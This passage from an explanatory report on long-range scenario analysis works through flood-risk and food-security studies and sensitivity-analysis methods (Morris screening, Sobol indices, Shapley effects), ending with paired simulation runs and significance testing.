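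If climate change makes small floods 1.5 times as likely, large ones twice as likely and extreme ones three times as likely, the average without the barrier about doubles, to 15 + 20 + 12 = $47 million, while the average with the barrier triples, from $4 million to $12 million. The barrier makes the risk much smaller in dollars but increases its relative growth, and a report could truthfully emphasize either effect.

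*Global drivers of future river flood risk* (Winsemius, Aerts and colleagues, 2015) does the same thing on a world scale. It projects the yearly damage that large rivers do to cities, using a hydrological model, several climate models and three cells of the grid: SSP1 with RCP2.6, SSP3 with RCP6.0 and SSP5 with RCP8.5. It does this once with no flood defences and once with partial protection, in which high-income countries can withstand a once-in-100-years flood and all others only a once-in-five-years flood. It assumes that no better defences are built before 2080.

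In the fossil-fuelled world of SSP5, annual flood damage without defences rises more than tenfold, from just over $1 trillion to $13.7 trillion in 2080, with a range of $11.1 trillion to $17.0 trillion across the climate models. Partial protection lowers the 2080 figure to $4.4 trillion, but that is at least 20 times today's level with partial protection. The proportional increase is larger because, as in the port city, the floods that still get through are the rare ones, whose frequency increases most.

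Winsemius and colleagues attribute 66 to 87 per cent of the increase in damage to rising GDP, depending on the scenario, and the remaining 13 to 34 per cent to climate change. Because a richer world can bear larger losses, they repeated the calculation with damage as a share of GDP.

| World flood damage, % of GDP | Today | 2080, SSP1 + RCP2.6 | 2080, SSP3 + RCP6.0 | 2080, SSP5 + RCP8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
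| No protection | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.77 |
| Partial protection | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Average damage as a share of world GDP falls in two of the three scenarios without defences, but rises in all three with them. Without defences, rich countries lose the largest share of their GDP, at 2.4 per cent, and most future growth happens in places that lose a smaller share, so growth tends to lower the world average. Once rich countries have defences, they lose 0.12 per cent, less than the places that are growing, so growth raises the world average.

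Dividing damage by GDP also changes which driver matters most in some regions. In Africa, economic and population growth explain most of the rise in damage measured in dollars, but climate change is by far the strongest driver of damage as a share of GDP, because growth increases both the damage and the income that pays for it. In Southeast Asia, the growth of cities on flood plains is the larger cause by either measure.

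The shares look different again when the outcome is the number of people affected. Ward and Winsemius (2018), in *River Flood Risk*, a background study for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, project that floods could affect 134 million people a year by 2050 in the most extreme scenario, compared with 39 million now. They attribute about two thirds of the increase to climate change and one third to population growth. These shares aren't directly comparable with those for the dollar figures, which are for a different date. Still, it would be a mistake to call flood risk "mostly economic" or "mostly climatic" without saying which outcome is being measured.

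The flood model can be partly checked against past losses. Reported river flood losses from 1980 to 2010 averaged 0.12 per cent of world GDP, though with a large uncertainty. The model gives 0.25 per cent with partial flood protection and 1.57 per cent with none. It therefore has to include protection, and even then its estimate is about twice the reported figure, perhaps because many losses go unreported and perhaps because data on the world's flood defences are poor. Winsemius and colleagues trust the model's relative changes more than its absolute amounts. This check covers only the present, so it can't show whether the model responds correctly to a warmer climate.

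### Many paths inside one scenario

Each SSP normally supplies a single population path for each country. *Probabilistic Scenario-Based Assessment of National Food Security Risks* (Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues, 2023) replaces that path with a distribution and projects food security in Egypt and Ethiopia to 2050. Its outcome measure compares the calories people need with the calories the national food system provides.

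Researchers begin with a statistical model of births and deaths that generates perhaps 100,000 possible futures for a country. They rank these by fertility in 2050 and call the bottom third low, the middle third medium and the top third high, then do the same for life expectancy. They use the SSP narratives to choose which thirds to combine. For a country with high fertility, SSP3 specifies high fertility and short lives, so its scenario draws on the top third for fertility and the bottom third for life expectancy. This gives "high" an exact meaning for each country, which the original narratives did not provide.

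An economic model turns the average population of each scenario into GDP and labour, and the RCPs supply temperature and rainfall. Five SSPs and six RCPs would make 30 pairs. The study uses six that climate modellers have already tested, from SSP1 with RCP1.9 to SSP5 with RCP8.5. Equations fitted to data from 1990 to 2018 then project food supply and water stress, which is the percentage of available fresh water that a country withdraws. The risk index combines the two concerns:

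index = 100 × (calories needed ÷ calories available + γ × water stress) ÷ (1 + γ).

The weight γ is zero when water stress is below a threshold, and otherwise equals the amount by which water stress exceeds that threshold. The study tests thresholds of 10, 20 and 40 per cent.

Adding the water term reverses Ethiopia's result in every scenario, from a steep fall in risk as food supply grows to a steep rise. This is because the model projects that water stress will go from about 35 per cent in 2018 to between 300 and 500 per cent in 2050. At 300 per cent and the most lenient threshold, γ is 2.6 and the water term alone puts the index at about 217, so Ethiopia would score above 200 even with unlimited food. Egypt, one of the driest countries on Earth, has stayed near 120 to 125 per cent, so it seems likely that the equations have been extrapolated far beyond the data they were fitted to.

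Koundouri and colleagues also combine the six scenarios, using the weights of three imaginary policymakers. One weights every scenario equally, an optimist puts half the weight on the mildest, and a pessimist puts half on the most severe. The results, which the researchers describe as robust, hardly change with the weights. But reweighting cannot reveal an error in the water equations, because all six scenarios rely on the same ones. The probabilities also cover less uncertainty than they appear to, since only population varies at random within a scenario, while income and climate follow a single path.

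The study contradicts itself on Egypt. It concludes that Egypt can expect no significant risk in the next 30 years, but its results show the risk rising until about 2040 under all three sets of weights, and it describes both countries as facing significant challenges.

### A flood model small enough to check by hand

The models in these studies are too large for a reader to see how their parts combine. For the port city, a model with one multiplication is enough:

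yearly loss = exposure × hazard × unprotected share.

Each of the three drivers has two levels, and all the numbers are invented. Exposure, which depends on the social and economic scenario, is 1 if the city keeps its present amount of property and 3 if that amount triples. Hazard is 1 in today's climate and 2 in a warmer one where floods do twice the damage to the same unprotected property. The unprotected share, which depends on technology and on what the city builds, is 0.8 if protection is weak and 0.4 if it is strong. A loss of 1 is what today's city would lose in an average year in today's climate with no protection.

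| Exposure | Hazard | Unprotected share | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

This is a full factorial design, like the eight flood simulations in *AutoCF*. The losses range from 0.4 to 4.8, a factor of twelve, although no single driver changes by more than a factor of three. Their mean is 1.8, but that is the expected loss only if all eight cases are equally likely, and the model contains no probabilities. A loss of 2.4 occurs twice, once for a large city with weak protection in today's climate and once for an equally large city with strong protection in a warmer climate. The worst case occurs in the warmer climate when the city's property has tripled and 80 per cent of it is unprotected.

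## How are drivers ranked by their influence on the outcome?

A council that can afford only one study will want to know which of the three drivers in the flood-loss table matters most. Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find out, dividing the variation in a model's results among the assumptions behind it. The methods require from a few model runs to several hundred thousand. The ranking can depend on which method is used, and changing the range of values assumed for one driver can reverse it even when the method stays the same.

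### Changing one driver at a time

The simplest method is to change one driver from its baseline value, record the result, and reset the driver before changing the next. With one alternative value per driver, this takes one baseline run plus one run per driver, or 4 runs for the port city and 51 for a model with fifty drivers.

Suppose the baseline is today's city in today's climate with weak protection, which loses 0.8 a year. Tripling the property adds 1.6, the warmer climate adds 0.8, and strong protection removes 0.4, so protection ranks last. But in the worst case, where the city loses 4.8 a year, strong protection removes 2.4, six times as much, because there is more property to protect and the floods are worse. Both figures are correct, but someone who sees only the first will think protection hardly matters.

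This dependence on the other drivers is called interaction, and a one-at-a-time analysis misses it. The best case in the table has a loss of 0.4, and raising each of the three drivers alone adds 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding these increases to the starting loss predicts 2.0 when all three are high, but the model gives 4.8. The method is reliable only for linear models, in which a given change in a driver always adds the same amount.

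Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, use geometry to explain the problem with changing one driver at a time. If three drivers are the dimensions of a cube and the baseline is its centre, this method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the runs lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and that ball fills about half the cube's volume. With ten drivers, the equivalent ball fills a quarter of one per cent. The comparison exaggerates the problem a little, since any finite number of runs leaves almost all of the space untouched. But several drivers are extreme together at the corners, and the flood model's largest losses occur there.

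### Morris screening

When a model has dozens of drivers, analysts often want to find the few that matter before devoting many runs to them. *Design of Experiments for Screening* calls this screening. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, Morris (1991) proposed doing it by changing one driver at a time from many random starting points.

The computer picks a random combination of drivers and changes one of them by a fixed step. It keeps that change, moves another driver, and continues until each has moved once. Every step gives an "elementary effect", the change in the result divided by the size of the step:

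EEᵢ = [f(x with driver *i* moved by Δ) − f(x)] ÷ Δ.

The analyst repeats this from new starting points and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each driver's effects. The mean measures the driver's overall influence. A large standard deviation shows that the effect depends on the starting point, either because the driver interacts with others or because the outcome responds nonlinearly to it. The method can't distinguish between the two.

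This can be applied to the flood model by scaling each driver from 0 at its low level to 1 at its high level. Raising exposure then adds 0.8, 1.6, 1.6 or 3.2 to losses, depending on the other two drivers, with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Raising either hazard or the unprotected share adds 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 2.4, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Protection now ties with hazard instead of coming last. Losses rise in a straight line with each driver, so all of the spread comes from interactions between the drivers.

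The method needs *N* × (*D* + 1) runs for *D* drivers and *N* starting points, according to *Sampling Designs*, part of the documentation for the software library pyDOE3. The user guide to scenario software from the engineering company AFRY recommends four levels per driver and ten starting points. For fifty drivers, that means 510 runs, whereas running every combination of levels (a full factorial design) would take more than 10³⁰.

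The mean of a driver's effects can mislead if the driver pushes the outcome up in some futures and down in others. Rising income might increase flood losses in a city that builds on low ground and reduce them in one that spends the money on sea walls, and the two effects could average to zero. Pujol and Weber's *morris* function for the R programming language therefore also calculates the mean of the absolute values. They strongly recommend putting the drivers on a common scale first, since drivers measured in dollars and metres would otherwise have effects of very different sizes. The drivers must also vary independently of one another.

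Sixteen years after Morris's paper, Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, remarked that people still rarely used the method. Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni (2009), in *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties*, offered a screening design for models with strong interactions. With enough runs, the same simulations also give accurate estimates of each driver's share of the variance.

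### Sobol indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol developed the best-known indices of that kind. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. If the eight cases in the flood table are equally likely, their mean is 1.8 and their variance is 1.76. A driver's first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y),

where Y is the outcome, Xᵢ is the driver, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome when the driver has a particular value. For exposure, the average loss is 0.9 at the low level and 2.7 at the high level. The variance of those two averages is 0.81, and 0.81 ÷ 1.76 = 0.46. Hazard and protection each have an index of 0.20.

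A first-order index of 0.46 means that learning the city's future exposure would reduce the variance of its losses by 46 per cent on average. The three indices add up to 0.87, so interactions among the drivers account for the other 13 per cent of the variance.

The total index also includes a driver's share in interactions. The analyst holds all the other drivers fixed, measures the variance that this one still causes, and averages over the settings of the others:

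Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all drivers except Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y).

With the other two drivers at their low levels, changing exposure moves the loss between 0.4 and 1.2, a variance of 0.16. For the other three combinations of those drivers' levels, the variances are 0.64, 0.64 and 2.56. The four variances average 1.00, which gives exposure a total index of 0.57. Hazard and protection each have a total index of 0.28. The total indices add up to more than 1 because an interaction between two drivers is counted in the index of each.

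Analysts use the first-order index to decide which driver to pin down first, and the total index to decide which drivers they can safely ignore. Using the first-order index to rule out drivers can cause serious errors. Iooss and Prieur (2017) study the formula Y = X₁ + X₂X₃ in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. If all three drivers are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, X₂ has a first-order index of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. Its total index is 0.5, so an analyst who dropped it would lose half of the variation.

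Variance may also be the wrong quantity to divide among the drivers, since it counts an unexpectedly small loss in the same way as an unexpectedly large one. Suppose the council cares only whether yearly losses exceed 4. This happens in one of the eight cases, when all three drivers are high, so the drivers tie, even though exposure has the most influence on the size of the loss. Each driver has a first-order index of 0.14 and a total index of 0.57.

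This method needs many more model runs than screening does. Iooss and Prieur estimate several hundred or several thousand runs for each driver, which would be impractical for a model that takes a day to run. Analysts usually respond by fitting a metamodel, a fast statistical approximation, to a limited number of real runs and then using it in place of the model. This adds the approximation's errors to the model's own.

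### Shapley effects for drivers that move together

Sobol indices have a clear meaning when drivers vary independently, but long-range drivers seldom do. For example, richer countries tend to have fewer children and better schools. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, illustrate the problem with an outcome that is the sum of two drivers that vary equally. If the drivers are independent, each has a total index of 0.5. If they always move together, both total indices are zero, because once an analyst knows one driver, the other adds no information. An analyst who ignored drivers with a total index of zero would then ignore both, even though together they fully determine the outcome.

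Shapley effects come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among partners. The analyst reveals the drivers one after another and records how much more of the variance each one explains when its turn comes. A driver's Shapley effect is its average contribution over every possible order:

Shᵢ = average over all orders of [V(earlier drivers and *i*) − V(earlier drivers)] ÷ Var(Y).

Here V is the variance explained by the drivers in the brackets. In the flood model, exposure contributes 0.81 when it comes first, 0.90 when it comes second, and 1.00 when it comes last. These average 0.90, so its Shapley effect is 0.51. Hazard and protection have 0.24 each. The three effects add up to 1, apart from rounding. Drivers that interact share the interaction's contribution equally. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) recommends the measure partly because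 it is never negative, unlike some other attempts to extend Sobol's approach to correlated drivers.

Shapley effects have an awkward property of their own. Suppose flood losses depended only on the amount of property in the city, and an analyst also included the number of dentists, which has no effect on floods but has a correlation of 0.9 with property. For drivers with a normal distribution, Iooss and Prieur's formulas give:

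| Measure | Property | Dentists |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total index | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |

The number of dentists has a Shapley effect of two fifths, although the model doesn't use it. Cho and Joseph consider this a serious defect. They favour a related measure, proportional marginal effects, which gives zero importance to a driver the model doesn't use. In one of their examples, a driver with a coefficient of only 0.001 has a Shapley effect of 0.20 because it is correlated with a strong driver, while its proportional marginal effect is about 0.0000005. Whether the Shapley result is a mistake depends on the purpose. Knowing the number of dentists would help someone predict flood losses, but changing that number would not reduce them.

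Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. For a test formula with only three drivers, Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 evaluations. They then got satisfactory estimates from a metamodel fitted to 200 runs, but the estimates deteriorated quickly when they used fewer runs and the metamodel became less accurate. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) reduces the computation with a rank-based method that estimates all the Sobol indices and Shapley effects from a single sample. The number of combinations is still a problem for exact calculations, since twenty drivers have more than a million subsets. Cho and Joseph therefore discard inactive drivers first.

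Analysts can avoid correlation altogether with a factorial design, but implausible combinations then count as much as any others in the ranking.

### Scores from regression trees and random forests

Analysts who already have a large ensemble can rank its drivers with a regression tree, without running the model again. The tree splits the runs into two groups by the value of one driver, using the split that makes the outcomes within each group as similar as possible. It then splits each group again in the same way. A driver's importance score is the total reduction in variance from all the splits that use it.

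For the flood table, the best first split is on exposure, which removes 0.81 of the 1.76. In both resulting groups, splitting on hazard or protection would work equally well. If the program happens to choose hazard, those splits remove another 0.45, and a third round of splits on protection removes the last 0.50. But if the analyst stops the tree after two rounds, protection gets a score of zero, even though it has exactly the same influence as hazard and the choice between them was arbitrary.

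A random forest reduces this problem by averaging hundreds of trees. Each tree uses a random sample of the runs and considers only a random selection of drivers at each split, so hazard and protection would each be chosen about half the time. Another common way to score a driver is to shuffle its values among the runs and measure how much worse the forest's predictions become.

These scores describe the fitted forest, so they are only as reliable as its predictions of the original model. Scores based on splits tend to favour drivers with many possible values, since these offer more places to split. When drivers are correlated, the scores may divide importance between them or assign it to the wrong one, so an irrelevant driver such as the number of dentists could easily score well. The forest also can't learn about a region of the cube that contains no runs.

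### How the ranges decide the ranking

Every measure so far has put exposure first for the size of the flood loss. Suppose a new study of the city's growth persuades the council that property will increase by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5, instead of somewhere between 1 and 3. The average loss stays at 1.8, and nothing about floods or sea walls has changed. The variance falls from 1.76 to 1.01, and the ranking reverses:

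| Driver | First-order, exposure 1 or 3 | First-order, exposure 1.5 or 2.5 | Total, exposure 1 or 3 | Total, exposure 1.5 or 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Hazard | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Protection | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The ranking of drivers depends on the range the analyst assumed for each one. A driver can come last because the outcome barely responds to it, or because someone gave it a narrow range. Experts tend to set their high and low estimates too close together, so drivers from a field full of overconfident experts may look unimportant.

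The ranking also depends on the probabilities assigned to values within a range. If exposure can still be 1 or 3 but the council thinks tripling is 90 per cent likely, exposure's first-order index drops to 0.16 and the other two drivers' indices rise to 0.38 each. Such probabilities are hard to justify under deep uncertainty, and treating the eight cases as equally likely also assumed probabilities.

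Interested parties can exploit this freedom. Saltelli and colleagues note that regulated companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to discourage regulation, while regulators tend to play it down. An analyst could try to avoid the problem by measuring how the outcome responds to an equal percentage change in each driver. In the flood model, a 10 per cent change in any driver changes the loss by 10 per cent, so all three tie. This describes the equation correctly but doesn't account for the possibility that a city's property triples while its hazard only doubles.

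### Ranking the drivers of carbon dioxide emissions

A large study of the SSPs illustrates these difficulties. In *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues (2017) used six integrated assessment models to rank five groups of drivers by their influence on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry. The drivers were population, income per person, energy intensity (energy used per unit of economic output), the availability of fossil fuels, and low-carbon technology. The study left out emissions from land use and kept assumptions about carbon capture fixed.

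The analysis started from SSP2, the middle pathway, and moved five drivers to their values in SSP1 or SSP3. For each driver, one run changed only that driver, which gave its individual effect. Another run changed the other four and left that driver at its SSP2 value. Subtracting the result of this second run from the result with all five changed gave the driver's total effect, including its interactions with the others. In the flood model, for example, raising exposure alone increases the loss from 0.4 to 1.2, an individual effect of 0.8. When hazard and the unprotected share are already high, raising exposure increases the loss from 1.6 to 4.8, a total effect of 3.2.

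This design needs only 23 runs per model: one for each of the three pathways, and two in each direction for each of the five drivers. It captures interactions between drivers with much less computation than Sobol indices require, but it covers only scenarios close to the three pathways. Each model repeated the 23 runs with a carbon price that reached $30 a tonne in 2040.

The table gives the median total effects without a carbon price, as percentage changes in cumulative emissions relative to SSP2. The figures in brackets are the range across the six models.

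| Driver | To SSP1, 2010–2050 | To SSP3, 2010–2050 | To SSP3, 2050–2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy intensity | −10 (−18 to −6) | +9 (+2 to +29) | +24 (+4 to +44) |
| Income per person | +5 (+3 to +8) | −9 (−21 to −3) | −44 (−86 to −35) |
| Fossil fuel availability | −2 (−8 to 0) | +4 (0 to +8) | +17 (0 to +21) |
| Low-carbon technology | −2 (−6 to +2) | +2 (0 to +6) | +4 (+2 to +11) |
| Population | −1 (−2 to 0) | 0 (−1 to +1) | +1 (−5 to +8) |
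| All five | −12 (−20 to −5) | +13 (−3 to +31) | +10 (+8 to +35) |

Energy intensity and income are the two most important drivers, with or without the carbon price. They push emissions in opposite directions, because SSP1 is richer than SSP2 but uses energy more efficiently, while SSP3 is poorer but uses it less efficiently. A modest overall change can therefore result from two large ones, as in the last column. The effect of a driver also depends on the others. Raising income from its SSP2 level to its SSP1 level would increase emissions by 8 per cent if nothing else changed, but by only 5 per cent if the other assumptions already matched SSP1.

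The choice of model changes the size of the drivers' effects much more than it changes which drivers have the largest effects. Across models, the effect of SSP3's energy intensity to 2050 ranges from 2 to 29 per cent, and moving all five drivers to SSP3 raises emissions over that period in some models but not in others. The order of the top two drivers is also not stable. In the move to SSP3, energy intensity has about the same median effect as income before 2050, but a much smaller one afterwards.

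Population ranks last partly because the models respond less to it than to other drivers, and partly because the SSPs' population paths diverge slowly and differ little before 2050. Marangoni and colleagues point out that the ranking depends on how widely each driver varies across the pathways. When they adjusted the effects for how far each driver moved, fossil fuels and technology became more important. The ranking is good evidence about which differences between these three pathways drive emissions in these models, but it does not show that population growth has little effect on emissions.

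### How often do published analyses fall short?

Many published rankings use much weaker methods. Saltelli and colleagues looked for the 20 most cited papers on sensitivity analysis published between 2012 and 2017 in each of 19 fields. They read 324 papers and kept the 280 that contained a relevant analysis. Of these, 41 per cent used a global method, which changes several drivers together or repeats one-at-a-time changes from many starting points. Another 34 per cent changed one driver at a time from a single baseline, and in the remaining 25 per cent the method was unclear or absent.

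One-at-a-time analysis is acceptable for linear models, but only about 7 per cent of the papers clearly used a linear model, while 61 per cent clearly used a nonlinear one. Fields that depend on large models did not always do better. In earth science, 11 of 43 papers had a global sensitivity analysis and 13 had a one-at-a-time analysis. Of all 280 papers, 24 had no sensitivity analysis, only an uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the results vary but does not identify the causes.

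The review's main finding was that 42 per cent of the papers failed to explore the space of assumptions properly. That figure depends on how unclear cases are counted, and elsewhere the review gives a range from just over 20 to 65 per cent. Saltelli has also spent much of his career developing global methods, so he is not a neutral judge of competing ones. More importantly, the reviewers did not rerun the models. They showed that many rankings lack support, but not that they are "false", as the review's title claims, since a poor method may still rank the right driver first.

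The reviewers give plausible explanations for the bad practice. Changing one driver at a time makes the result easy to interpret, because any change must come from that driver. Moving many drivers together makes a model more likely to crash, although the reviewers count this as an advantage because it exposes programming errors. Researchers also copy the methods of highly cited papers. Finally, an honest analysis may produce a wider range of results than the person who paid for it wants to see.

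### Influence, cause, control and the value of learning

Even a well-made ranking measures only how much each driver's assumed variation changes one model's outcome. In *The future of sensitivity analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues distinguish several purposes of sensitivity analysis, including understanding a system, finding the data most worth collecting, and supporting decisions. People often use a ranking for a different purpose than the one it was made for.

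A high rank doesn't prove that a driver is causally important. The dentists had a high first-order index but no causal role. An important cause can also rank low. The port city floods because it stands on low ground beside the sea, but its location has an index of zero because it is the same in every scenario. And if the model's equations are wrong, the ranking describes the equations rather than the city. Saltelli and colleagues give the same warning about sensitivity analysis in general.

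A driver's rank also doesn't show how far a policy could move it. Exposure leads the original ranking, but if planning rules could only reduce future property from 3 to 2.8, they would save 0.18 a year, averaged over the levels of hazard and protection. Strong protection saves 1.2 a year on average, although protection's total index is only half of exposure's. Income ranks near the top in the emissions study, but hardly anyone proposes lowering incomes as a climate policy.

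The value of learning more about a driver is a separate measure, because it depends on whether the knowledge could change a decision. Marangoni and colleagues recommend work on modelling energy demand, because demand has a large effect on projected emissions and current models represent it poorly. This is a sensible way to improve the projections, but better projections may not change a government's best policy.

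To calculate the difference in the flood model, suppose again that the eight cases are equally likely and that strong protection costs 0.5 a year. It saves an average of 0.6 a year if property doesn't grow and 1.8 if it triples. The council should build it either way, so a study of future property is worth nothing for this decision, even though exposure has the highest index. If protection costs 1 a year, the council should still build it if it can't learn more first, because the average saving is 1.2. But if it learned that property would not grow, it would be better off by 0.4 a year not building, because protection would cost 1 and save only 0.6. There is an even chance of that, so a study that settled the question would be worth up to 0.2 a year.

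## How is the effect of a scenario measured?

Whether strong protection is worth its price depends on how much it saves, and the flood-loss table contains several answers. Strong protection halves the loss in every case. The saving is 0.4 a year for today's city in today's climate, 0.8 if the climate warms, 1.2 if the property triples, and 2.4 if both happen. The average is 1.2. Each of the four savings is a scenario effect, the change in the outcome measure when one scenario replaces another and all else stays equal:

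effect = Y(new scenario, *z*) − Y(baseline, *z*).

Here Y is the outcome measure and *z* is everything held fixed, including the other drivers, the model and the weather. An analyst who reports a single number has chosen one *z* or averaged over several, and has also chosen a baseline, a way to express the difference, a part of the distribution, and a date.

### Baseline, scale, tail and date

The baseline should describe what would happen without the change being assessed, which may differ from what happens today. If the city would improve its walls anyway and reach an unprotected share of 0.6, a programme that brings the share down to 0.4 produces only half of the savings above. Percentages also depend on which scenario is the baseline. The same difference in monetary losses is a 50 per cent cut if the baseline is weak protection and a 100 per cent increase if it is strong protection.

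When the drivers multiply, as they do here, a relative effect is easier to apply across different futures than an absolute one. But it doesn't include the absolute size of the change. For example, if an expert thinks a safeguard would halve the risk from advanced AI, the amount of risk it would remove still depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

The effect on the average can differ from the effect on the worst cases. The barrier that cut average flood damage from $24 million to $4 million a year had no effect on the extreme flood that costs $4 billion. In the flood-loss table, if all the cases are equally likely, strong protection lowers the chance of a loss above 1 from 75 to 50 per cent, above 2 from 50 to 25 per cent, and above 4 from 25 per cent to zero. Protection therefore reduces the risk by a third, by a half, or completely, depending on which loss threshold is used.

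The date matters because effects grow, shrink and sometimes change sign. If the city's property triples steadily over eighty years in an unchanged climate, strong protection saves 0.4 a year at the start, about 0.7 after forty years and 1.2 at the end. Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*, compared seven climate models under three of the IPCC's older emissions scenarios. On average, the high-emissions scenario, A2, did not become warmer than the medium one, A1B, until 2070, but it was half a degree warmer by 2100. Comparing the two scenarios' temperatures for 2050 would therefore give the wrong sign for the long-run difference.

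### Running the same storms twice

Many risk models include chance, so two runs of the same scenario give different results. To measure a scenario effect, the analyst has to separate it from this noise. She can average over a great many runs, or she can pair them, giving both scenarios the same random storms. In Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, the variance of the average difference over *M* pairs is

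Var(average difference) = [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] ÷ *M*,

where Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes under the baseline and the new scenario. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when a bad year in one tends to be a bad year in the other.

Suppose the computer draws a storm level for each year, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Today's city loses 0.8 times that level with weak protection and 0.4 times with strong protection. If the two scenarios use separate storms, the covariance of their losses is zero and the variance of the difference in losses is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If they use the same storms, the covariance is 0.32 and the variance falls to 0.80 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.16, so the analyst needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

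Unpaired runs can also look absurd. If the storm levels follow an exponential distribution, which has many mild years and a few terrible ones, strong protection appears to increase the loss in a third of the unpaired comparisons. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, describe the same problem in models of disease, where introducing a vaccine can seem to make an epidemic worse. (Occasionally it really does in the model, through some chain of knock-on effects, but noise makes this look more common than it is.)

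Modellers usually pair runs by reusing the seed, the starting value from which a computer produces a fixed sequence of random numbers. Buffalo and colleagues explain why this fails with the example of a placebo vaccine. The vaccine has no effect, but the program still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether it worked. In the baseline run, that number decided something else, such as how long a patient took to recover. Every later event therefore gets a different number than it did in the baseline run, and the two epidemics diverge even though the vaccine does nothing. A flood model would have the same fault if the strong-protection scenario drew an extra number to decide whether a gate jams.

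Klein and colleagues avoid this by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers and each simulated person a fixed place in that sequence. For some applications, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold. Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, so that the order in which the program runs no longer affects the number.

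Proper pairing also lets an analyst see whom a policy helps. Suppose a house has a 10 per cent chance of flooding with weak protection and a 4 per cent chance with strong protection. The computer draws one number between 0 and 1 and uses it for both cases. Below 0.04 the house floods in both, between 0.04 and 0.10 it floods only with weak protection, and above 0.10 it stays dry in both. Nobody can sort real houses this way, because each house can be observed under only one level of protection.

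Even with bad pairing, the averages will be right if there are enough runs. Good pairing removes only simulation noise. It doesn't correct errors in the model, so if the model simulates the wrong storms, both scenarios will include them.

### Analysis of variance

An average effect of 1.2 does not show how the effect varies with the other drivers. Analysis of variance splits the results into an overall mean, an average effect for each driver, and a remainder. The mean of the eight flood cases is 1.8. On average, high exposure adds 0.9 to this mean and low exposure subtracts 0.9. The corresponding figure is 0.6 for both hazard and protection.

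If these effects simply added up, the worst case would be 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.9, and the best would be 1.8 − 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.3, a year in which floods pay the city money. The model gives 4.8 and 0.4. The gaps are the interactions, and they have variances of their own:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.81 | 46% |
| Hazard | 0.36 | 20% |
| Protection | 0.36 | 20% |
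| Exposure with hazard | 0.09 | 5% |
| Exposure with protection | 0.09 | 5% |
| Hazard with protection | 0.04 | 2% |
| All three together | 0.01 | 1% |

The first three shares equal the drivers' first-order Sobol indices. The other four make up the remaining 13 per cent, most of which involves the amount of property.

Whether drivers interact can depend on the scale used to measure losses. If the analyst takes the logarithm of each loss, multiplication becomes addition and the interactions disappear. The benefit of protection therefore doesn't depend on the climate when measured as a percentage, but it doubles when the climate warms if measured in money.

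### Why a significant difference may be tiny

In a field experiment, researchers usually follow an analysis of variance with a significance test. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue that modellers should drop these tests, because they can get whatever p-value they like by running the model more times.

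Suppose a flood-warning leaflet lowers the city's yearly loss by 0.001, and the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.001 and the p-value is about 0.32, so the effect is not statistically significant. With a million pairs, the same difference is ten standard errors from zero and the p-value is below 10⁻²², although the effect is still too small to be useful.

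White and colleagues give the real example of a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs. Its builders tested three equations for how lobsters hunt, using about 24,000 results in all. The p-value was around 10⁻¹⁵, but when the builders looked at the results, they concluded that the choice of equation hardly mattered. The effect size supports them, since the choice of equation explains about 0.6 per cent of the variation if their test statistic is treated as coming from an ordinary one-way analysis of variance.

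White and colleagues also object that the test is unnecessary, because the programmer gave the scenarios different equations and so already knows that they differ. This is a little too strong, since a change to a large model can turn out to have no effect on the outcome, which may be useful to know. But well-paired runs show this more directly than the test does. The placebo scenario should give exactly the same epidemic as the baseline, in which case no test is necessary, and any difference means the program has a fault.

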